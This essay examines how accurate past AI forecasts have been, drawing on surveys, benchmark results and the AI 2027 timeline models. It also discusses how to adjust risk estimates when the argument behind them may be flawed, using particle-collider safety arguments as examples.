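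The last item shows how much a grade can depend on which version of a forecast one grades, and it can also depend on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before combining them, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were grading their own work, and to their credit they preferred the method with the less flattering result. They should have expected roughly this outcome, with events running behind the scenario, since they had written it around their most likely year and their medians were later.

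Cotra's benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she scored predictions for the end of 2025 that she had registered in December 2024. Her predictions were too high for nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the top score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she registered her predictions, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Her revenue forecast was much too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She points out that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful the technology will be.

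Her forecasts for 2026 look more like everyone else's. Her median for the same three companies' revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, and according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. The final figure will probably be above her median but could easily be below her 80th percentile of $300 billion. She also listed five tasks that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026 and expected to be right about roughly four of them. She was wrong about writing a paper from scratch that would be publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, since Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

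More examples of excessive optimism appear in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that checks public predictions about AI. Most of the ones that came due in 2025 had overestimated progress:

- Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.
- Dario Amodei had said that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of code, which the review marks as false "in the relevant sense" for September 2025.
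- The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI by the end of the year.
- Another forecaster expected 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was about 37%.

The review describes its collection as a convenience sample and acknowledges a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive by then. Predictions that little will change also rarely attract attention. The collection is therefore good evidence that bold short-term predictions usually fail, but weak evidence about forecasters in general.

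Marking predictions true or false also hides how far off they were. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That counts as a failure, but OpenAI published its computer-checked solution about eight months after his deadline. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey was off by nearly three decades.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about technologies other than AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters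 in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions in their own fields, experts were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters.

### Benchmarks, money and politics

A survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a closer comparison between forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of its effects. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

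| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
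| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. They somewhat overstate the respondents' skill, because o3 came out while the survey was open, and people who answered late already knew that scores had reached 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Still, the median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while most of the panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The respondents, a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts, thus did far better on this benchmark than the panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who had several more months of evidence.

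Forecasts of revenue missed by the most, partly because the survey relied on an outdated figure for OpenAI's revenue, from August 2024. Epoch AI tried to correct for this. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Cotra, who took the same survey and came third out of the 421 respondents, made the same mistake from the same starting figure, so her result adds little independent evidence. But Todd found that a different group also underestimated revenue growth a year later. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

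The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings went up. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, from medium to high, though the median forecast for that increase was only 30%. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but they hadn't expected it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, went unresolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework, an outcome the survey hadn't included among its possible answers.

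People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right about the longer term. Someone can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but expect them to have little effect on the economy. In Todd's comparison, he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, even though many of them had underestimated both benchmark scores and revenue.

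Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters have done much better on AI's technical development than on politics and culture. The main evidence is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning, that agents would follow chatbots, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological systems, and AI changing people's political views. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

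Nardo argues that technical forecasters predicted capabilities well because they could extend a straight line on a logarithmic graph, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no such line for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or how the public will react to an accident. As governments and voters gain influence over AI development, a good record of predicting capabilities becomes a less reliable guide to whose next forecasts will be right.

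It is plausible that politics is inherently harder to predict than AI capabilities, but the evidence comes from two scenarios that share an author. Capabilities were also easier to predict only for people who expected the trends on the graphs to continue. Superforecasters could have extended the same lines in 2022, but they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. Kokotajlo's failed political forecasts also all predicted dramatic change within a few years. A cautious forecaster who expected propaganda, online communities and the structure of Chinese industry to stay much as they were would have scored well on all of them. Bold forecasts happened to suit AI capabilities, which did change dramatically. Showing that politics is inherently harder to predict would take a set of equally bold political and technical forecasts, written down in advance by many people.

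### What surveys of AI researchers measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of its kind. In autumn 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but gave 2116 for a similar milestone. A year earlier, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence had been 2060, so it moved 13 years closer in a single year. Over the previous six years it had moved by only one year, from 2061.

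ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared between the two surveys, so the researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts. But for 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If respondents had worked out when machines would be able to do everything from their forecasts for individual tasks, the two sets of dates should have shifted by more similar amounts. Many respondents seem to have revised a general impression instead.

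The 69-year gap is harder to explain. High-level machine intelligence means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour, the 2116 milestone, means machines could do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Yet researchers have put the two more than sixty years apart in all three surveys since 2016.

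Grace and colleagues consider several explanations without settling on one. Respondents to the occupation questions first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking of concrete jobs may have made the whole project seem harder. They may have pictured physical work in one case but not in the other, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be feasible, as the question specified. The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption appeared only with the earlier milestone.

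Another change in wording has a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would have a 50% chance, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. The combined forecast of 2047 is therefore an average of two quite different answers. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally in both years, though, so the 13-year shift isn't a product of the wording. Even the later of the two dates was closer than the combined forecast from 2022, which was 37 years away.

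In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander checked the 2016 survey of 352 experts against what had happened since. Of the milestones he could score, six came earlier than the experts' median dates and six came later. Only one forecast was badly wrong. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not. They gave the right year, 2023, for AI writing a good high-school history essay.

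The repeat survey in the summer of 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones had happened by early 2023, all earlier than the median dates, and the researchers surveyed had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. A computer had beaten top poker players in 2019, but researchers three years later put this milestone in 2027. ChatGPT arrived three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, which respondents had put four to ten years away.

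The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates the bias in the forecasts, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late. It is fairer to consider all 32 milestones. If the researchers had been calibrated, about three of the 32 would ever happen before the date they gave a 10% chance. Eight did so within months of the survey, which is still too many, although five of the nine early milestones arrived with a single product.

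Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, and give about the same number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical expected date moved three years later, half as much as it would have if respondents had kept giving the same number. If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck, because the milestones happened to arrive after about the number of years respondents usually give. The answers on mathematics fit this account. In 2023 researchers expected a solution to something like a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years. In December 2024 they expected one in about 30 years, and OpenAI's computer-checked proof came less than two years later.

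### Overconfidence and the experience of being wrong

A forecast can be too early or too late even when its range is wide enough. It is hard to check from memory whether people's ranges are too narrow, so the computer scientist Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked his readers to record their forecasts. Many people he spoke to had very confident opinions about where AI was going. He thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier, and that it was hard for anyone to remember what had seemed impossible then.

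Psychologists call excessive certainty in one's own beliefs overprecision. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020) reports three experiments on it. In the first, 446 people looked at photographs of strangers, guessed their weights and said how likely their guesses were to be within ten pounds. On average they were 66% sure but right 36% of the time.

The second experiment gave the opposite result, with intervals that were too wide. Participants gave 50% intervals for people's weights and for the number on a ball drawn from a cage of one hundred, and these contained the weight 69% of the time and the number 66% of the time. Any fifty numbers would have made a perfect 50% interval for the ball. In earlier research that Moore and Schatz mention, people made their 50% intervals about as wide as their 98% intervals, which may explain the result. Someone who gives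 nearly the same range whatever percentage they are asked for will be too cautious at 50% and overconfident at 98%. So a forecaster's 90% interval can be far too narrow even if her 50% interval is about right.

In the third experiment, some participants predicted how surprised they would be. On a seven-point scale, they expected a surprise of 3.6 if they were wrong, but reported 4.8 when they were wrong. When they were right, they were less surprised than they had predicted. People therefore seem to expect to be right more strongly than they admit. A forecaster who says she expects surprises may find them much more jarring than she had supposed.

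Being surprised did not reliably make people less confident. In the second experiment, surprise had no detectable effect on confidence in the next round. In the third, more surprise led to slightly lower confidence, and average confidence fell from 60% to 53% over twenty rounds. Even then, participants were about equally confident about coin flips and weights, although they were right on 61% of the coin flips and 40% of the weights. Participants learned the correct answer within moments of each guess. AI forecasters may wait years for an outcome and see only a few in a career, which gives them much less opportunity to learn, although they may care more about getting it right.

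A handful of intervals can establish little about one forecaster, as Todd's record shows. Three outcomes fell inside the intervals in his formal forecasts and two fell outside. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, assuming the questions were independent. Todd's two misses are even weaker evidence of poor calibration because they were on benchmarks that tend to rise together.

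### How much weight the record can bear

Many forecasts about AI take years to check. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. More than three quarters of the questions from the 2022 tournament are still open, and the next large group resolves in 2030. Metaculus has a longer record on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, only 56 of them about AI. The forecasts scored better than a simple statistical rule, by 1.25 overall and 0.88 on AI. The smaller margin on AI could mean that AI is harder to predict, or that Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

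Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were much more accurate than members of the public, but as individuals they did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. A high score on such questions may mostly reflect a habit of expecting continuity, which would be little help in predicting a technology that might break with the past.

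The tournament's participants had also estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100, and the institute compared these estimates with their scores on the resolved short-term questions. The correlations were all close to zero. More accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the others, so readers can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimate of the risk to believe.

No single correction would have improved all of these forecasts. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would have helped the superforecasters of 2022 and Todd in August 2025. It would also have improved Cotra's revenue forecast, but made her benchmark forecasts from December 2024 worse. To learn from past errors, a forecaster has to consider which group she resembles, what kind of quantity she is predicting, and whether she has already adjusted for the previous round's mistakes.

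Almost no data exist for scoring predictions that reach decades ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) discusses the best-known study of expert forecasting, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and what people were predicting. The main study had no data directly about forecasts more than three to five years ahead. A few small supplementary exercises looked further, and the last of their questions will have answers in 2097.

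## When the model behind a forecast is wrong

Outcomes may take decades to expose a flawed model, and for some risks the first informative outcome would be the catastrophe itself. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) proposed a way to allow for flaws in advance. They wrote the paper as the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was about to begin experiments that some people feared would destroy the Earth.

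A calculated probability depends on the argument behind it. If an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance if the expert's theory, assumptions and arithmetic are all good enough. The chance that the expert has made a mistake could be far higher than one in a billion.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The expert's figure is P(X|A), the probability of X given A. Anyone deciding what to do needs P(X), the overall probability of the catastrophe:

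P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The first term covers cases where the argument is sound, and the second covers cases where it is flawed (¬A). The second term needs two numbers the expert hasn't supplied: the chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of the catastrophe if it is.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, so both numbers are one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was flawed.

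The formula also applies to a claim that something is impossible. An expert who proves that a catastrophe can't happen has shown that P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because the proof may contain an error.

Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about one in 16,000. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws should be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted, so one in a thousand looks optimistic. Retractions are only a rough guide, though, because physicists may make fewer errors than biomedical researchers, and 38% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 had causes other than honest error.

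### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with a theory of gravity. They build a model by choosing positions, speeds and masses, and deciding which other planets to include. They then calculate the probability of an impact. The argument is sound only if all three parts are:

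P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Here T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. With probabilities of 99%, 95% and 98%, for example, the argument has about a 92% chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues ask for "adequate" theories and models because even a false one can be good enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics works for many problems but not for the orbits of electrons. A climate model that predicts global temperature well may be inadequate for predicting local rainfall.

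Errors in calculation are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Some errors appear only under extreme conditions. Programmers took nine years to find a bug in a standard Java search routine because it affected only very large lists. Such errors are especially worrying in calculations about rare catastrophes, since ordinary experience won't test those calculations.

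The Castle Bravo nuclear test, on 1 March 1954, went wrong because its designers' model was incomplete. The designers, at Los Alamos, had predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They understood the relevant physics but had left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes, so expertise and care don't guarantee an adequate model.

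Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He used the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through it to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which generates heat inside the Earth. A physicist who left it out today would be making a modelling error, but for Kelvin it was an unlisted possibility, and he could have checked every step of his work without discovering it.

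### The particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, physicists considered whether it could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert all the ordinary matter around it into more strange matter. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for a very long time without destroying the stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

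The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a serious flaw, missed by experts, in an influential argument for its safety. If such disasters did happen, nobody would be left on the affected planets to notice, so every surviving observer would see a planet with an unbroken safety record. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the annual risk was below one in a trillion, lower than the original bound. Correcting the error gave no reason to think the collider was dangerous.

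For the Large Hadron Collider, the main fear was that it would create a black hole. Physicists answered with three arguments:

- Several theories imply that such a black hole would quickly evaporate.
- A black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived.
- Even a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or would be of a kind that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

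Each argument backs up the previous one in case it fails. Ord and colleagues approve of this structure but object to treating the result as final. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Even if P(X|A) is that low, nobody should be that confident overall, because no long chain of physics reasoning is reliable enough to justify it.

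The collider has since run for years without a disaster. This can't show whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million, because a safe run was almost certain either way.

### Doubt can lower an estimate too

It might seem that doubt about an argument makes its conclusion less certain but gives no reason to move the probability up rather than down. Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

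P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Doubt about a model moves the estimate towards what the forecaster would believe if the model were flawed. An estimate of one in a billion can barely fall, so doubt almost always raises it. Very high estimates go down for the same reason. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that AI will automate AI research by a certain date. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed, and would give the event a 50% chance in that case, her overall probability is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%.

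Doubt about a model can raise or lower an estimate near the middle. Halstead made an adjustment of this kind in cutting the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Someone would make the same cut if they thought the model had a 25% chance of being flawed and put the event at 30% if it was flawed. If they put it at 90% instead, the same doubt would raise their forecast to 75%. A critic who argues for a lower probability therefore needs both a flaw in the model and a reason to expect a lower figure without it.

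The adjustment matters more when the original estimate is small. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong can raise a 10% estimate to 10.09% at most, but it can multiply a one-in-a-billion estimate by as much as a million. The adjustment can therefore change how a very unlikely catastrophe ranks against other risks.

### A guess in the second term

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is usually a guess, and the result depends heavily on that guess. The table starts from a calculated risk of one in a billion.

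| Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the last row, the flaw makes no difference because the forecaster has equally strong reasons for confidence that don't depend on the argument.

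Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely a collider disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they ask how low that probability would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster follows has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw then has to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it.

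This is a good reason to ask for more analysis, but it doesn't show that the risk is above the limit. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in a safety report leave its conclusion true, and that the history of cosmic rays would make a disaster very unlikely even if half the report were wrong. That reply supplies the missing argument, but someone would have to check it too.

Ord and colleagues also address the objection that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that nobody knows of any mechanism by which it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The colliders differ because physicists had proposed specific mechanisms by which they might cause one.

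### No argument can certify itself

No argument can fully account for the possibility that it is mistaken. An expert can add a chapter on the possible errors in a report, for example, but that chapter may contain errors too.

A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is hard to get. If half the flaws that would invalidate the first argument would also invalidate the second, the chance that both fail is one in 2,000, so the second argument only halves the doubt. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend having other people repeat the calculations and using separate theories and models to estimate the same risk. They also suggest setting up a team of critics to argue with the assessors, and testing the method on smaller, more common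 events whose outcomes are known sooner.

Their own paper could also be wrong. They suppose, pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance it is so flawed that people should take safety reports at face value. Giving 90% of the weight to the original estimate of one in a billion and 10% to the adjusted estimate of one in a million still yields about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

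### One wrong input in Cotra's 2020 model

AI forecasts use simpler mathematics than collider physics, but their inputs are much less reliable. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors, which put the arrival of human-level AI around the 2050s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing and calculated when there would be enough.

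Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that much of this held up. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and Cotra's estimates of spending and the falling price of chips were close. Her main error was in algorithmic progress, the software improvements that let researchers train an equally good system with less computation. She expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%.

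Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress because the researchers had been able to aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found instead that progress is much faster on difficult tasks, where many improvements remain, than on an easy one like matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

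The error mattered so much because growth compounds. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, it put the forecast growth of effective computation (computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) at 3.6-fold a year, when the actual growth was 10.7-fold. If human-level AI needed a trillion times more effective computation than was available in 2020, getting there would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When a reviewer put updated figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, its forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

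In Ord and colleagues' terms, the broad theory was adequate and the arithmetic was right, but the model was not good enough to give the date. Cotra had let users change the inputs and had discussed which ones mattered most, but the forecast still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as forecasters' current median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident partly because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency.

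Astral Codex Ten also criticises people who concluded from the model's uncertainty that they didn't need to worry. Many of them were right that the model could be wrong, but its forecast turned out to be too slow.

### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 models

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. One of them extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% success. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the previous one. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, all the later doublings add up to a finite period:

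4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The task length therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. If AI starts with 15-minute tasks, it needs about 28 months to reach tasks that take a human a month. If it starts with 15-nanosecond tasks, which are 60 billion times shorter, it still reaches them within 45 months, less than a year and a half later.

The model switched to another method before the curve reached infinity, so the infinity alone doesn't refute the model. titotal's stronger objection was that the forecasters had little evidence for this particular curve and had treated the 10% figure as certain, even though the dates depended heavily on it. The forecasters had given the accelerating version roughly 40% to 45% of the weight.

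Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought some acceleration was plausible, because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to need fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also considered their model the least bad one available. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project added that it had never said people should trust the model completely and that its members used other evidence too. titotal declined to offer an alternative, expecting that it would also be very shaky and that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident.

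Both sides had a point. The best available model can still have a large chance of being flawed, in which case a forecaster should use it but give considerable weight to what she would believe without it. Publishing detailed curves whose shape comes largely from judgement is harder to defend, unless readers can easily tell which parts are based on judgement.

The group replaced the model in December 2025, but the new one was still highly sensitive to how strongly progress would accelerate. METR (2026) noted in January that there is a good argument for eventual acceleration, since an AI that could do everything would have no upper limit on task length, but METR had little data on how strong the acceleration would be. Another important input was the task length that an Automated Coder would need to manage. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of that length from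 three years to one in April because the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

### Three methods agree in August 2026

By August the AI Futures Project had found two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolated AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group preferred, extrapolated coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers at those companies. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. They took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust, and it was one reason they felt somewhat more confident.

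In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because it drew on other methods and a fuller model.

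Staff at Anthropic had reported a fourfold uplift in April, and the surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. With those figures, the same calculation would have given a date of about May 2027. Kokotajlo suspected, with good reason, that the staff overestimated how much AI helped them. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among programmers, though it thought its own result was too low. He also chose a longer doubling time, partly out of respect for other researchers' opinions. So two defensible readings of the evidence gave dates a year apart in the same simple model.

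The agreement between the methods was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Each method estimated in a different way how advanced an AI would have to be to count as an Automated Coder. But the group then fed each estimate into the same model of how AI progress speeds up, so a mistake in that model would affect all three dates.

### METR's report and the November revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The doubling applies to well-defined tasks.

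From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7-fold speed-up, which had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive August distribution. Treating the acceleration as multiplicative gives a similar figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The 1.7-fold speed-up put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that overall progress was behind the scenario.

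The group first responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched this figure. Each future uses a different combination of the model's uncertain inputs, so filtering selects the combinations that fit the evidence. When it also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved later, because futures that fit both figures tend to have slower growth.

Filtering is a standard way to update a forecast after a surprise that the model allows for, but it can't fix a model that is wrong, because the remaining simulations still follow the original equations. The researchers were also selecting from the far tail of their distributions, where a simulation may match November's figure for the wrong reason, such as an unusual combination of inputs. That simulation could then predict the following year badly.

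They therefore compared the filtered model with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, using the November figure alone | February 2027 |
| AI's judgement about research, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of measured AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its work is automated | late 2027 |
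| Uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which suggests their dates are too late, but the staff reports may be too optimistic. The group now thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027. This was a large change even for Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, who in August had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The agreement between methods is again weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company over the same few months.

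### What had failed

The group hypothesized that its model's inputs or structure might be wrong. One leading explanation concerned coding by AI systems just short of the Automated Coder, which fits the model's history. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor did, in significant part because it assumed a smaller AI speed-up to research before that point. METR's report pointed to a much larger speed-up at that stage.

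Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how large the effect on researchers would have to be. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
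2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter about equally, the effective amount of labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of acceleration, the necessary uplift might be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about twelvefold. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November. Cotra's measure is broader because it includes all research work, but the gap is large enough to suggest that either uplift was much higher than Kokotajlo thought or Cotra's chain of assumptions is wrong. Cotra also squares METR's figure, which magnifies any error in it. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Cotra's first two steps would turn that into a labour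 uplift of only about three, close to what Kokotajlo had expected. The lower figure could also mean that other companies were accelerating less than Anthropic.

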